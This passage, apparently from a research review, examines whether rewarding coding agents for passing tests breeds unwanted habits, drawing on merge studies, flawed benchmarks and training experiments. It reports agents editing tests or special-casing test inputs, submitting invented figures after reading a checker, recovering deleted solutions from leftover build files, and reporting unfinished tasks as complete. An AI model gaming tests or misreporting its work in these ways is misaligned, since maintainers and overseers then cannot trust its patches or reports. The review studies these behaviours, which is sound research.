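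The reviewers also recorded which faults each pull request contained:

| Fault | Failed the tests (11 runs) | Passed the tests (4 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Central function missing or wrong | 100% | 25% |
| Too few tests of its own | 91% | 100% |
| Documentation missing or below standard | 89% | 75% |
| Formatting, style-check or type errors | 73% | 75% |
| Other quality problems, such as verbose or brittle code | 64% | 50% |

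All four passing runs lacked adequate tests, which was enough to rule them out. In the later study, METR asked maintainers to ignore this fault, so the two studies' methods differ more than they seem to. The human fixes in the SWE-bench sample were also smaller, changing about 17 lines on average, compared with more than 500 in the 2025 study.

Apart from missing or wrong functions, the faults were about as common in failing runs as in passing ones. If verbose or brittle code helped this agent pass, we might expect more of it in the passing runs. But with only four passing runs, one pull request changes the share with a given fault by 25 percentage points. Even with more runs, these counts could not isolate a habit's effect on passing.

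Neither study compared a model before and after reinforcement learning, so neither can show where the faults came from. The agents had only one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a patch after the first review. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the quality problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of producing mergeable work.

The harness may also matter, and each study used only one. *Position* (Gorinova, Shaposhnikov and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6's success rate on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, ranged from 58.0% in one harness to 79.8% in another. Although these are test scores, they are a reason to treat METR's gap as a property of the model and harness together.

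### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems.

In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required a particular implementation. One problem is to make a diagram tool use the type annotations in Python code. The hidden tests import a function called "get_annotation", which isn't mentioned in the description. An agent that solves the problem but gives its function another name fails, because the tests can't start without that import.

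In another 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the task description did not specify. For example, one task describes a function in the mathematics library SymPy that finds roots in modular arithmetic but misses the root zero. The original pull request fixed this issue and two others, and the tests cover all three. Models often made the requested fix correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

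Faults like this could encourage unwanted habits if they also occur in training tasks. An agent that fixed only the missing root would score 0, while one that rewrote the function more broadly might pass. The reward would then favour changing more than the user asked for. However, OpenAI audited a benchmark, and it is unclear how often training tasks have such faults.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems OpenAI selected because a strong model often failed them. It amounts to 82 problems, or 16% of the 500 in SWE-bench Verified. These problems still matter for METR's assumption that every failing patch is unacceptable. If METR's sample contained the same share of them, and every attempt at them failed the tests but deserved merging, the adjusted gap would shrink from 24 to about 8 points. METR's side check suggests a much smaller correction. It found a wrongly rejected patch on only one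 of 27 issues, though METR had not chosen those patches at random.

Some models pass faulty tests because they have memorized the answer. One task from the web framework Django requires a parameter, "edit_only", that the description does not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for at least some tasks. A model can therefore pass by using knowledge that would not help it fix a new bug.

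OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro instead. Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* describes precautions against many of the same faults. People rewrote the issue descriptions, added lists of requirements and checked whether the tests were relevant and gave stable results.

Those precautions were not enough, and in July 2026 OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* withdrew the recommendation. An automated filter had flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and they judged 249 to be broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark is unusable as it stands.

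The SWE-Bench Pro audit found that overly strict tests and hidden requirements could make correct work fail. It also found tests that covered too little of the requested feature, so incomplete work could pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents did so in 4.1%. By then, the best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of the solutions that passed may be incomplete, and some that failed may be correct.

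Gorinova and colleagues trace many of these problems to grading against a single reference solution. They recommend testing for behaviour that any valid solution must show, for example by comparing the submitted code with several different implementations. Such tests would reduce both errors in judging behaviour, but they wouldn't show whether the code duplicated an existing function or suited the project's design.

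### Larger changes and vaguer requests

Even with perfect tests, SWE-bench tasks would cover only part of what people ask coding agents to do. Cursor built an internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its own engineers' sessions with coding agents:

| | CursorBench | Public benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Median number of lines changed | 181 | 7–10 |
| Median length of the request, in characters | 390 | 1,185–3,055 |

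The figures for lines changed compare CursorBench with SWE-bench Verified and a multilingual version of SWE-bench. A larger change gives the agent more choices that the tests may not check, and it gives a reviewer more to read. Shorter requests also leave more of what the user wants unstated.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer reports that a scoring job ends with the message "failed after 3 attempts", although the second and third attempts succeeded. The engineer asks the agent to find and fix the bug, and points it to a section of code and some logs that also contain unrelated warnings. The fault is in a build tool, which translates the code in a way that keeps the error from one attempt and raises it again after a later attempt has succeeded. An agent could easily suppress the final error without fixing the bug, and that patch might pass a narrow test.

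CursorBench covers more than correctness, but it can't be used to measure the same gap as METR's study, because Cursor has not published how often its engineers would merge patches that pass the tests. METR's main study used small, well-described fixes compared with CursorBench's tasks, so the gap could be quite different on tasks like Cursor's.

### Reviews of newer models

The newest model METR tested, Claude Sonnet 4.5, dates from 2025. For 2026 models, the closest evidence comes from Cognition, the company that makes the coding agent Devin. In *Introducing FrontierCode*, Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) asked maintainers of 36 open-source projects to write 150 tasks and the criteria for grading them. Some criteria are blockers, and a maintainer would refuse to merge a patch that failed one. Others cover qualities such as readability, and failing these would not necessarily stop a merge.

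FrontierCode uses programs for most of the checks that programs can do, including whether the patch touches unrelated files. It uses a language model to judge qualities such as readability and design. It also runs the agent's own tests on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Tests that pass there don't detect the problem the agent was supposed to fix.

In one task, the agent has to replace every printed warning in a program with a call to a new function, LOG_WARNING. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the rest directly to the error output. The program behaves correctly, but if someone later changes where LOG_WARNING sends its text, the first line will go to one place and the rest to another. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch scored zero.

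A patch that passes all the blockers gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. The average score is therefore

$$\text{score} = \text{share passing all blockers} \times \text{average score of those patches}$$

and since no patch can score more than 100%, the share passing all blockers is at least as high as the score. On the 100 hardest tasks in the first version, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 34.3%.

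Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) uses larger tasks with more blockers than version 1.1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5%, down from 54.6% on version 1.1, and GPT-6 Astra scored 42.8%, down from 53.3%. At least 45.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's patches therefore passed every blocker, and the share could be considerably higher. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* notes that Cognition reports a separate pass rate for that version, and that runs score zero if they use the internet unfairly.

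These figures show that recent models often fall short of a maintainer's written criteria, but they don't measure the gap that METR measured. The blockers include correctness, so a low score may just mean the agent did not solve the problem. To isolate that gap, Cognition would have to report how often patches passed the correctness tests but failed another blocker. The standard may also be stricter than the one maintainers apply in practice. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the code the project merged, and Cognition's audits often found missed edge cases in the merged code. Cognition also has a commercial interest in how people evaluate coding agents.

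Decisions on real pull requests avoid the artificial setting, but the tasks and contributors are harder to compare. Gorinova and colleagues cite a collection of 456,000 pull requests by coding agents, in which acceptance rates ranged from 35% to 64%. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) looks only at pull requests meant to make software faster. Projects merged 41% of those by agents and 80% of those by people.

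The difference in merge rates between agents and people reflects more than judgements of the code. Projects merged 95% of agents' pull requests and 96% of people's once a reviewer had formally approved them. Without formal approval, they merged 12% of agents' pull requests and 61% of people's. Some of the human contributors may have been trusted developers who could merge their own work.

A merge doesn't prove that the work is good, either. *Merged, Not Measured* tested the speed of 30 merged fixes and found that 18 met its standard for a real improvement, while nine brought no significant gain or made the software slower. In 17 of 28 merged fixes, the accompanying tests also passed on the unfixed code, so they would have failed FrontierCode's check on the agent's own tests.

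## Do training experiments show that the reward causes these habits?

A maintainer who rejects a verbose patch can't tell whether the verbosity comes from pretraining, fine-tuning or the reward for passing tests. To show that the reward causes a habit, an experiment has to track the habit in one model through reinforcement learning, or compare copies of the same model trained on different rewards.

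Suppose the share of an agent's patches with a catch-all error handler rises from 10% to 30% while it trains on test results. The model may have learned the habit in earlier training, but the rise happened during this stage. Clipping or an unusual choice of tasks could have contributed to it, as well as the reward. If a second copy of the model trains on the same tasks with a different reward and ends at 12%, the difference between the rewards accounts for the 18-point gap. A third copy trained with random rewards would show how much the share rises when the reward doesn't depend on the code.

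Some of the over-editing experiments used these designs. Other experiments cover a wider range of behaviour, from reading more files to cheating.

### More reading, drafting and checking

In *CodeMidas*, Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) recorded how an agent's working habits changed while its reward depended only on tests. They built 5,545 tasks from 3,185 open-source codebases by removing a working feature and asking the agent to write it again. The reward was 1 if the code passed hidden tests and 0 if it did not. The model, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, attempted each task 32 times. On 200 similar tasks outside the training set, its pass rate rose from 35.0% to 44.7%.

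| Habit | Measure | Early in training | Late in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration | Different read and search requests before the first edit | 27.2 | 40.1 |
| Drafting | Share of new code that already appears in the reasoning | 0.36 | 0.63 |
| Checking | Different verification commands after the last edit | 2.03 | 2.53 |

To measure drafting, Ye and colleagues cut each piece of new code into overlapping 16-character fragments and searched the agent's earlier reasoning for them.

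A maintainer would probably welcome most of this. When fixing the settings-file bug, such an agent might open export.py before changing the loading function, try out the new condition in its reasoning, and run the changed code on a corrupt file as well as an empty one.

Checking also fits the update rule. Within the same task and checkpoint (a saved version of the model), rollouts in which the agent wrote and ran its own checks passed 4.2 percentage points more often than the others (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 6.6). Because this comparison controls for task difficulty and the model's general improvement, the figure is closer to the causal advantage $q_1 - q_0$ than a plain tally would be. It may still be too high, because an agent that understands the feature can more easily both implement it and write a check for it.

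The commands in the table all ran after the last edit, so they couldn't change the test result. But when the agent runs a check, it doesn't know whether another edit will follow. If the check fails and the agent edits the code again, the table doesn't count that check. So training can strengthen the decision to check, even though the checks in the table led to no further edits.

The link to passing is much less clear for the other two habits. Rollouts with more exploration than the median passed 0.7 points more often, but the interval runs from −1.9 to 3.7. For drafting, the difference was 1.95 points, and the interval just reaches below zero. Exploration nevertheless grew by almost half. A small real advantage could explain this, since it would add up over many updates. Exploration may also help a lot in unfamiliar codebases and not at all elsewhere, which a comparison at the median would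 hide. Or it may have grown alongside another habit that helps.

The changes carried over to other kinds of tasks. On bug fixes from SWE-bench Pro, read and search requests rose from 23.1 to 35.5 and the drafting share from 0.30 to 0.65. The agent also took more turns, averaging 50.1 instead of 37.3. When it had to write a whole program from scratch, it explored more but finished in fewer turns (122.8 instead of 155.1), so the training did not simply make it do more of everything.

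These habits use computing time, and a user who follows the reasoning may read the same code twice. The person who reviews the patch mostly benefits, because the reward here encourages what the reviewer wants. *CodeMidas* supports the general claim that a test reward goes together with new working habits, including some that no test measures. It doesn't show that unwanted habits grow too, since Ye and colleagues did not measure comments, error handlers, edit size or reports. They also did no second run with a different reward, so their figures show the effect of this stage of training but not which part of it was responsible.

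### Tests that help the agent, and tests that help the reviewer

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compares different rewards from the same starting point. Its agent, built on Qwen3-Coder-30B, writes a patch and a test for it. Maintainers can keep such tests in the project to catch later mistakes. In METR's smaller study, even the pull requests that passed the hidden tests lacked adequate tests of their own.

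Mohsin and colleagues trained several copies of one fine-tuned model on the same issues, with the same number of updates and rollouts. For one copy, the reward depended only on whether the patch was correct, meaning it passed the benchmark's tests. Another copy also earned a reward for a test it wrote. To compute this reward, the harness made faulty variants of the agent's patch and measured what share the test caught. The reward fell if the test accepted a wrong patch or rejected a correct one. A further copy received extra credit on the assertions, the lines stating what the result should be, that caught a fault.

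Three measures show the effect on 270 issues outside the training set. The first is the pass rate, the share of issues that the agent's first attempt resolves. The second is the precision of the agent's tests, the share of correct repairs among those the tests accept. The third is how often the tests accept a correct repair that differs from the agent's own.

| Reward | Pass rate | Precision of the agent's tests | Correct alternatives accepted |
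|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 35.2% | 26.8% | 60.0% |
| Correct patch | 39.6% | 28.5% | 64.0% |
| Correct patch and good test | 40.7% | 38.4% | 72.0% |
| Same, with credit for individual assertions | 43.0% | 41.7% | 78.0% |

Training on correctness alone raised the precision of the model's tests by 1.7 points rather than making them worse. Adding a reward for good tests raised it by 11.6 points, with only a slightly higher pass rate. The same pattern appeared when the tests from every copy of the model were run on the same set of right and wrong repairs. The starting model's tests rejected 73.0% of the wrong repairs, compared with 78.0% after correctness-only training and 87.4% after the fullest training.

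We would expect this from the update rule. A test helps an agent pass if it leads the agent to fix something, so the outcome reward encourages tests that do this. The score doesn't depend on whether the test will still catch a mistake next year.

In another control, Mohsin and colleagues kept the total credit for assertions the same but shuffled it, so that it often landed on lines that had caught nothing. Precision fell from 41.7% to 31.5%, which shows that the model had learned from which lines earned the credit. Rewarding test code in general did not have the same effect. Reducing the weight of a correct patch in the overall reward raised precision to 43.2% but lowered the pass rate to 38.9%.

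The tests also changed. The median test from the starting model contained no assertions, so it could fail only by crashing. After the fullest training, the median test had 11 assertions and was 33 lines long, down from 42.

The pass rates for correctness-only and full training differ by 3.4 points, or about nine of the 270 issues, and chance could account for much of that gap. The gap in precision is larger. These results are good evidence that the choice of reward changes what an agent writes for other people to use. But they measure how well a test distinguishes right from wrong code, not whether it is tedious to read.

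### A model that took shortcuts and a sibling that rarely did

Cheating is easier to study than clumsy code because an experimenter can define it exactly and count it with a program. Experiments on cheating can therefore test more cleanly whether reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behavior earns reward, although many habits that annoy reviewers don't involve cheating.

In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models multi-step jobs, such as searching logs or building a small prediction pipeline, in an environment with shortcuts left open. One agent read the program that checked submissions and then handed in invented performance figures. A run counts as an exploit if the record shows that the agent took such a shortcut, even if the answer is right.

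DeepSeek-R1-Zero had the highest exploit rate, 13.9%, while DeepSeek-V3, built from the same pretrained model, had a rate of 0.6%. According to Thaman, V3's later training relied mainly on supervised fine-tuning, whereas R1-Zero went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The absolute numbers are small. If we count each task in Thaman's multi-task chains separately, the percentages fit 25 exploits by R1-Zero and one by V3, in 180 task runs each.

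Thaman considers the gap strong evidence of an association but notes that the sibling models differ in their post-training as a whole, not only in reinforcement learning. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in safety evaluation, calls the comparison suggestive evidence from one model family.

The comparison leaves out the pretrained model that both siblings share. If that model takes shortcuts in, say, 12% of runs, reinforcement learning added almost nothing, and V3's fine-tuning removed an existing tendency. If its rate is below 1%, reinforcement learning produced nearly the whole increase. Testing a pretrained model on such tasks is awkward because it hasn't learned to follow instructions or use tools reliably, but without that test, we can't tell which kind of training changed the rate.

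Commercial models with a lot of other training can take shortcuts rarely. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took none on the standard tasks. But models with rates near zero took more shortcuts on harder variants, and Thaman suggests that their training suppresses shortcuts only when the models can find an honest solution. This resembles one explanation for over-editing, that an agent rewrites a whole function when it can't find the faulty line. In both cases, the habit increases the reward mainly when the agent is stuck.

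### A few bad examples, greatly amplified

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) most clearly separates what a model starts with from what the reward adds. The model has to combine several numbers to reach a target, using each number once. It works on two files, one with the problem and one with a test, and can edit both. The training reward depends mainly on whether the test passes. A separate check, not used in training, determines whether the arithmetic solves the original problem. An attempt counts as cheating if it passes the test but fails this check.

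Khalifa and colleagues first trained eight models directly on this reward. Two learned to cheat, and the other six got better at the arithmetic even though the loophole was open to them throughout. A loophole that earns reward is therefore not enough by itself to make a model cheat, at least in training runs of this length.

They then fine-tuned the models that had stayed honest on 15,599 solutions by OpenAI's o4-mini, chosen only because they passed the test. Nobody had asked o4-mini to cheat, but it did in about 1.2% of these solutions, which is fewer than 200. Fine-tuning alone left the models' cheating rate near zero. During reinforcement learning, the rate rose sharply in some models, and Qwen2.5-7B's reached 96.3% by the end when it always chose its most probable next token.

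Khalifa and colleagues deleted the cheating solutions before fine-tuning, then repeated reinforcement learning with the same reward and loophole. Cheating stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The bad examples were therefore necessary for this model's cheating. The reward was also necessary, because the examples had little visible effect until reinforcement learning began.

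A habit that starts out rare can become common much sooner than one that starts out almost absent. If two habits have the same advantage but one starts at 1.2% and the other at 0.01%, the growth formula predicts that the first will reach 50% about 110 times sooner. Real training widens this gap because it uses samples, and an update has no example of a habit to reinforce if no attempt in the group shows it. A group of eight attempts has a 9% chance of containing at least one example of a habit that starts at 1.2%, but less than a 0.1% chance for one that starts at 0.01%.

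Khalifa and colleagues fine-tuned three smaller models on sets of 2,000 examples, varying the share that cheated. The models began cheating sooner when that share was 10% or 20% than when it was 5%. In Qwen2.5-3B, the cheating rate levelled off at about 19% with the 5% share and at around half with the larger shares.

The examples also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B, which had been trained on o4-mini's solutions, almost always altered the test. A 3-billion-parameter model that learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone altered the problem instead.

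The starting model matters in other ways too. Llama 3.1-8B hardly cheated even after the contaminated fine-tuning. The random-reward experiment by Shao and colleagues amplified a habit that was already common in Qwen2.5-Math. *Countdown-Code* adds that an informative but flawed reward can make a rare habit nearly universal.

A similar process could spread a habit such as the catch-all handler. If the fine-tuning examples come from an older agent and include such handlers, the new agent could learn to write them before reinforcement learning begins, and the reward could then strengthen the habit. But the comparison is limited, because cheating in *Countdown-Code* works nearly every time, whereas a handler might raise the pass rate by a few points or not at all. The models were also small, and each had only one turn to write its solution.

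The cheating spread to other programming problems. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models a few of the tests and had another model judge whether solutions that passed these tests were cheating. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share judged to be cheating rose from 4% before training to 41% after. For Qwen3-8B, it rose from 3% after fine-tuning to 17% after reinforcement learning. The judge agreed only moderately to substantially with human labels, so the exact figures are uncertain.

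MacDiarmid and colleagues studied Anthropic's own training in 2025. According to Thaman's summary, a model that learned to exploit its tests during reinforcement learning on coding tasks also misbehaved in other ways in some evaluations, including by committing sabotage. Training can therefore change behaviour well beyond the action that earned the reward. But deception and sabotage are very different from long comments, so the finding doesn't show whether a test reward changes how an agent writes.

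### What real training tasks let through

Fine-tuning data for coding agents often goes through the same filter as o4-mini's solutions, where a rollout is kept if its tests pass. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) took 873 rollouts that had been used to train the open model SWE-agent-LM-32B and ran the agent's patch and the correct fix on the same inputs. In 19.4% of cases, the two behaved differently in a situation that the issue described. Many of these differences were harmless, such as a different order of results. A language model reviewed the patches and judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong, with a range of 6.4% to 10.5% when a second model's verdicts were taken into account. No person checked the verdicts.

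This 6.9% can't be compared directly with the 1.2% in *Countdown-Code*, because some of the wrong fixes may be honest mistakes. Others were clearly cheats, such as a patch that checked for the exact case in the test and handled it specially. So the kind of example that started the cheating in the small models also occurs in real training data. A filter based only on test results would also let through bloated patches and needless handlers.

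Leaky tests did little damage in the study that Gupta and Joshi cite, but larger models find exploits that task designers did not foresee. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes tasks much like those in *CodeMidas*, in which the agent has to rebuild a feature that another agent deleted. As Composer 2.5 became more capable during training, it began to recover parts of the deleted code from files left over from earlier builds. Cursor noticed this with the help of monitoring agents but doesn't say how often it happened.

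To keep agents from finding leaked solutions, Ye and colleagues removed leftover build files from their tasks, sent agents to search for anything that gave the solution away, and dropped the tasks where a leak remained. Their agent's growing habit of reading more files was therefore useful. In an environment with leftovers, the same habit would lead an agent to the deleted code, and the reward would strengthen the search for it.

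### Why the cheating rate of a finished model says little about its training

*ImpossibleBench* measures cheating in finished models by changing tests so that an agent can pass only by violating the task description. On altered SWE-bench tasks, GPT-5 passed 76% of the time when one expected value was wrong, and 54% when the tests contradicted each other. Newer Claude models cheated less than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so cheating doesn't always increase with each generation.

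How often agents cheat depends heavily on their instructions. On short programming problems with contradictory tests, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% to 1% when it was instructed to stop and report flawed tests instead of working around them. OpenAI's o3 still cheated 33% of the time with the strictest wording. The same changes in wording made no significant difference on ordinary tasks. Cheating also nearly disappeared when agents couldn't see the tests, but they then solved fewer of the ordinary tasks.

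These results compare 2025 models whose training differed in many ways, but they do show that a trained habit need not appear everywhere. An agent could learn to exploit tests in one setting and still behave well when a user asks it to, so a survey of finished agents under a single prompt can easily miss or exaggerate what training has strengthened.

### An argument for rewarding outcomes alone

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026) view outcome rewards more favourably in *Explore More, Drift Less*. They trained Qwen3-14B on AppWorld, a benchmark in which an agent writes Python to operate simulated everyday apps. Each attempt at a task scored 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise. The trained model solved 86.9% of the standard test tasks, over 50 points more than before training. A 9-billion-parameter model trained with the same approach gained 16.6 points on SWE-bench Verified.

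Pu and colleagues argue that partial credit leads a model astray because the model can receive it for a rollout that is heading in the wrong direction. They write that a reward for complete success has "no proxy to drift toward". Their argument is consistent with the collapse that Xu and colleagues saw when they rewarded the fraction of tests passed, but it holds only if passing every test is the real goal. In AppWorld it nearly is, because the user wants a change in the apps and nobody has to maintain the Python code that made it. In a shared codebase, the code itself is the product, so passing every test is still a proxy for what the maintainer wants.

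Their analysis does help explain how useless habits could spread on hard tasks. If an agent passes a task 5% of the time, a group of eight attempts contains both a pass and a failure only 34% of the time. In the other groups all rewards are equal, so the agent learns nothing from them. When exactly one of the eight attempts passes, dividing by the standard deviation gives that attempt an advantage of +2.65 and each failure an advantage of −0.38. The passing attempt dominates the update, which gives equal weight to all its habits, whether or not they helped. With 32 attempts, 81% of groups have mixed results, so the agent has more chances to see the same task solved in different ways.

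The training also included a KL penalty and used each batch of rollouts for only one update, both of which limit drift. The results therefore show that an outcome reward can work well under careful conditions. They provide little evidence about readability, because the gains are in passing tests.

### Asking people to read the code during training

None of these experiments asked people to read an agent's patches from different points in an outcome-only training run. Kirchner and colleagues ran a similar experiment with mathematics solutions, which people found harder to check as training went on. Repeating it with a coding agent would show directly whether the effect extends to patches and reports.

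A run like the one in *CodeMidas* would be a good basis for this study, because its reward depends only on tests and Ye and colleagues evaluated the model every five steps. Maintainers would receive passing patches from the starting model and from later checkpoints, without knowing which was which. The researchers would ask them whether they would merge each patch and record how long each review took. To check the maintainers' understanding, the researchers could also ask what the patch does in a case that no test covers, such as a corrupt settings file.

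All the patches should come from tasks that both the early and the late model can solve. Otherwise the later patches would include solutions to harder tasks, which might be longer for that reason alone. Training a copy of the model on random rewards would show how much of any change comes from the training procedure itself. If readability fell with real rewards but not with random ones, the likely cause would be the information in the test results.

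The main obstacle is the cost of reviewers. If maintainers would merge 50% of the starting model's passing patches, the experiment would need about 390 patches from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 40%, or somewhat fewer if the same maintainer reviews both patches for a task. METR's maintainers reviewed 296 patches by models in total. For the checkpoints between the two versions, a program could count unnecessary changes, a measure that agreed well with reviewers' judgements in the study by Zhu and colleagues.

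## What else could explain the same habits?

A coding agent could write long comments and needless error handlers even if nobody had rewarded it for passing tests. It might have learned these habits in preference training or from the code it was trained to predict. The prompt might have left out the project's standards, or the agent might be unable to tell good design from bad. Some developers may want cautious, heavily commented code. Each explanation predicts something that the outcome-reward account does not.

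### Judges who prefer longer answers

Preference training often uses a reward model, which learns from pairs of answers to predict which one a judge will choose. In the standard formulation, the probability that the judge prefers answer $A$ to answer $B$ is

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the reward model's scores. Suppose judges compare equally good answers and pick the longer one 60% of the time. To match their choices, the reward model has to score the longer answer 0.41 higher, and training on its scores then makes answers longer.

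In 2023, Singhal and colleagues found that a reward for length alone reproduced most of the gains of RLHF in their experiments. They also found that rewards in ordinary RLHF rose largely because responses got longer, and they traced this to the reward models. *Beyond Passing Tests* (Kadam, 2026), a review of 628 studies of ways to improve generated code, notes that length bias also distorts the verdicts of language models that act as judges.

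Preference training best explains habits that a test reward explains poorly, such as how an agent words its final report. A reward based only on outcomes doesn't directly shape that wording, but the judges in preference training read the reports. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), by Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes reports by Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks that it had not finished. The reports typically played down or omitted what was missing. They often listed everything the agent had done, sometimes with neat checkmarks, which might impress a judge but can't affect a test result.

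If preference training is the cause, the habit should appear before reinforcement learning on tests begins, and also in answers that contain no code. The evidence for code is indirect because, as Kadam points out, the research on length bias in RLHF did not study code quality. Judges' preferences also cannot explain why edits grew in the experiment by Ke and colleagues, where the reward depended only on correct repairs.

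### Habits copied from existing code

Pretraining data includes code that no careful maintainer would accept. Paul, Zhu and Bayley (2025), in *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code*, gave Java tasks to four older models and counted code smells (signs that a program will be hard to maintain, such as duplicated code). The models did worse on the topics and difficulty levels where human code was also worse, as we would expect if they were imitating human code.

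On average, the models' code had 63% more smells than the reference solutions, ranging from 42% more for Falcon to 85% more for Codex. Imitation could still explain this excess. The reference solutions came from textbooks and highly rated answers on the programming site Stack Overflow, so a model that faithfully copied ordinary code would also have more smells than they did. These models probably had little or no reinforcement learning on tests, so a test reward is unlikely to explain most of their smells.

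Changing the training data is a more direct test. In an experiment described by Paul and colleagues, Xue and colleagues used a language model to clean up a collection of Python code, then fine-tuned two models on the result. DeepSeek-V2 then produced 79.6% fewer code smells, and Qwen-Coder 83.1% fewer. Paul and colleagues also describe a study in which models translated programs from one programming language to another. The smells in the translations resembled those the models had apparently learned for the target language, and did not come from the source programs.

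These counts depend on automatic detectors, which make mistakes. In another study, two people checked a sample of the issues that such tools had flagged, and both confirmed only 62.7% of them.

Models also increasingly learn from each other's code. Kadam cites an analysis of thousands of GitHub repositories in which a substantial share of the issues AI systems introduced remained in the latest version. Future models may train on that code. Fine-tuning a model on an older agent's rollouts can pass on the agent's habits more directly.

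If agents learn a habit by imitating examples, it should already be present after pretraining or fine-tuning, and it should vary with the programming language. Imitation explains less well the habits that people seldom show, such as the long deliberations in Composer 2's comments, and habits that grow during reinforcement learning without any new examples to copy.

### How much do better instructions help?

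An agent that has never seen a project's style guide will often break the guide's rules, however well it was trained. This explanation fits METR's view that better prompting would help, as well as the differences between harnesses running the same model.

If missing instructions are the main cause, adding them should largely remove the habit. Kadam tested this by asking four models for quality in general terms and checking their code with a program that looks for maintainability problems. With a single prompt, asking for quality increased the number of problems the program found in all four models' code. The complexity of the code and the scores from model judges hardly changed.

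A specific instruction worked better in the study by Zhu and colleagues, where asking models to keep the original code cut excess editing by about a third, though most of it remained. The results may differ because "write high-quality code" can sound like a request for more checks and documentation, while "keep the original code" specifies what to leave out.

Instructions may also lose their effect as a project grows. Kadam describes *SlopCodeBench*, a benchmark in which agents repeatedly extend their own code. In most runs, the code became wordier and its structure got worse. With explicit guidance on quality, agents started with better code, but it deteriorated at the same rate as without it. One possible reason is that an agent reads its earlier code before adding to it, so clumsy code becomes an example for the next step.

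Greenblatt had similar trouble when he tried to stop Claude Opus 4.5 from quitting early. The model often got around his instructions by making up excuses. He eventually found approaches that helped a lot, but they slowed the work and caused other problems.

### Can the agent tell good design from bad?

Perhaps agents write poor code because they can't do better. Judging a design means anticipating how other people will change the program later, which is harder than making a test pass. If so, the habits should fade as models improve and be worst on difficult tasks.

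There is evidence for both predictions. Kadam found that maintainability rises with general capability across 13 current models. Paul and colleagues found that model-written code had more code smells than human code, and that the gap grew with task complexity.

However, models can sometimes recognise a fault that they keep repeating. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5.5 label unnecessary edits using their codebook, although it was one of the heaviest over-editors in their study. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had completed all the instructions, it typically answered at once that it hadn't. Some programmers also report that agents keep duplicating code but can explain exactly why this is bad as soon as someone points it out.

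Kadam drew several solutions from a model and selected one with a ranking that gave extra weight to the program's count of problems. In most comparisons with the same number of model calls, this matched or beat methods such as planning and self-revision on measures that the ranking did not use. So models can often produce better code than their first attempt, though not reliably.

An agent that can recognise a needless edit with a codebook may still be unable to design a large system well, because planning a program that others will maintain for years is much harder. Limited ability is therefore a plausible explanation for poor structure in large changes, but a weak one for putting a checkmark beside an unfinished task.

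### When the developer wants the habit

A developer may also choose the behaviour that some users complain about. A beginner may want comments that an experienced maintainer would delete. A fallback that hides errors may be unwelcome in a payment system but useful in a script that has to run overnight. A paper on reward-seeking, described below, even treats the choice between catching errors and failing immediately as a neutral matter of style.

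If developers choose these habits, the habits should differ between companies with equally capable models and change when a company revises its guidelines or rewards. Cursor penalized unfinished to-do lists, which suggests that it didn't want at least that habit. But companies rarely disclose such penalties, and a difference between two companies' agents could also come from the tasks or data used to train them.

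### A habit or an aim?

An outcome reward could produce needless handlers in two ways. The agent might add them out of habit, because patches with handlers passed more often in training. Or it might work out what a grader (the person or program that scores its work) is likely to check, and add a handler to satisfy it. The patch would be the same either way, but an agent that aims at the grader's approval should stop adding handlers once it learns that this grader dislikes them.

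In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued against assuming that training produces an agent that wants reward. The reward in a policy-gradient update only scales the change to the parameters. If an agent fixes the settings bug by thinking about empty files, training makes it more inclined to think about empty files in similar cases, even if it has no concept of reward.

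But pretraining data includes text about reinforcement learning and graders. *demand characteristics a threat model for reward seeking* argues that training can amplify reasoning about what a task is testing, because this reasoning happens to produce well-rewarded answers. Turner's mechanism allows for this, since the update strengthens any thoughts that help the agent pass, including thoughts about the grader.

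OpenAI found that o3 reasoned more about how it was being rewarded, graded or overseen as its capabilities training went on. The increase appeared in capability tests, alignment tests and games.

Theory doesn't settle whether models are more likely to learn to think about reward or to learn drives specific to one setting. According to a comment on *physics of rl toy scaling laws for the emergence of reward*, training on many kinds of tasks may favour thinking about reward, which can help in all of them, but the specific drives may be easier to learn because they point more directly to strategies that work in their setting.

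### Changing what a model believes about its grader

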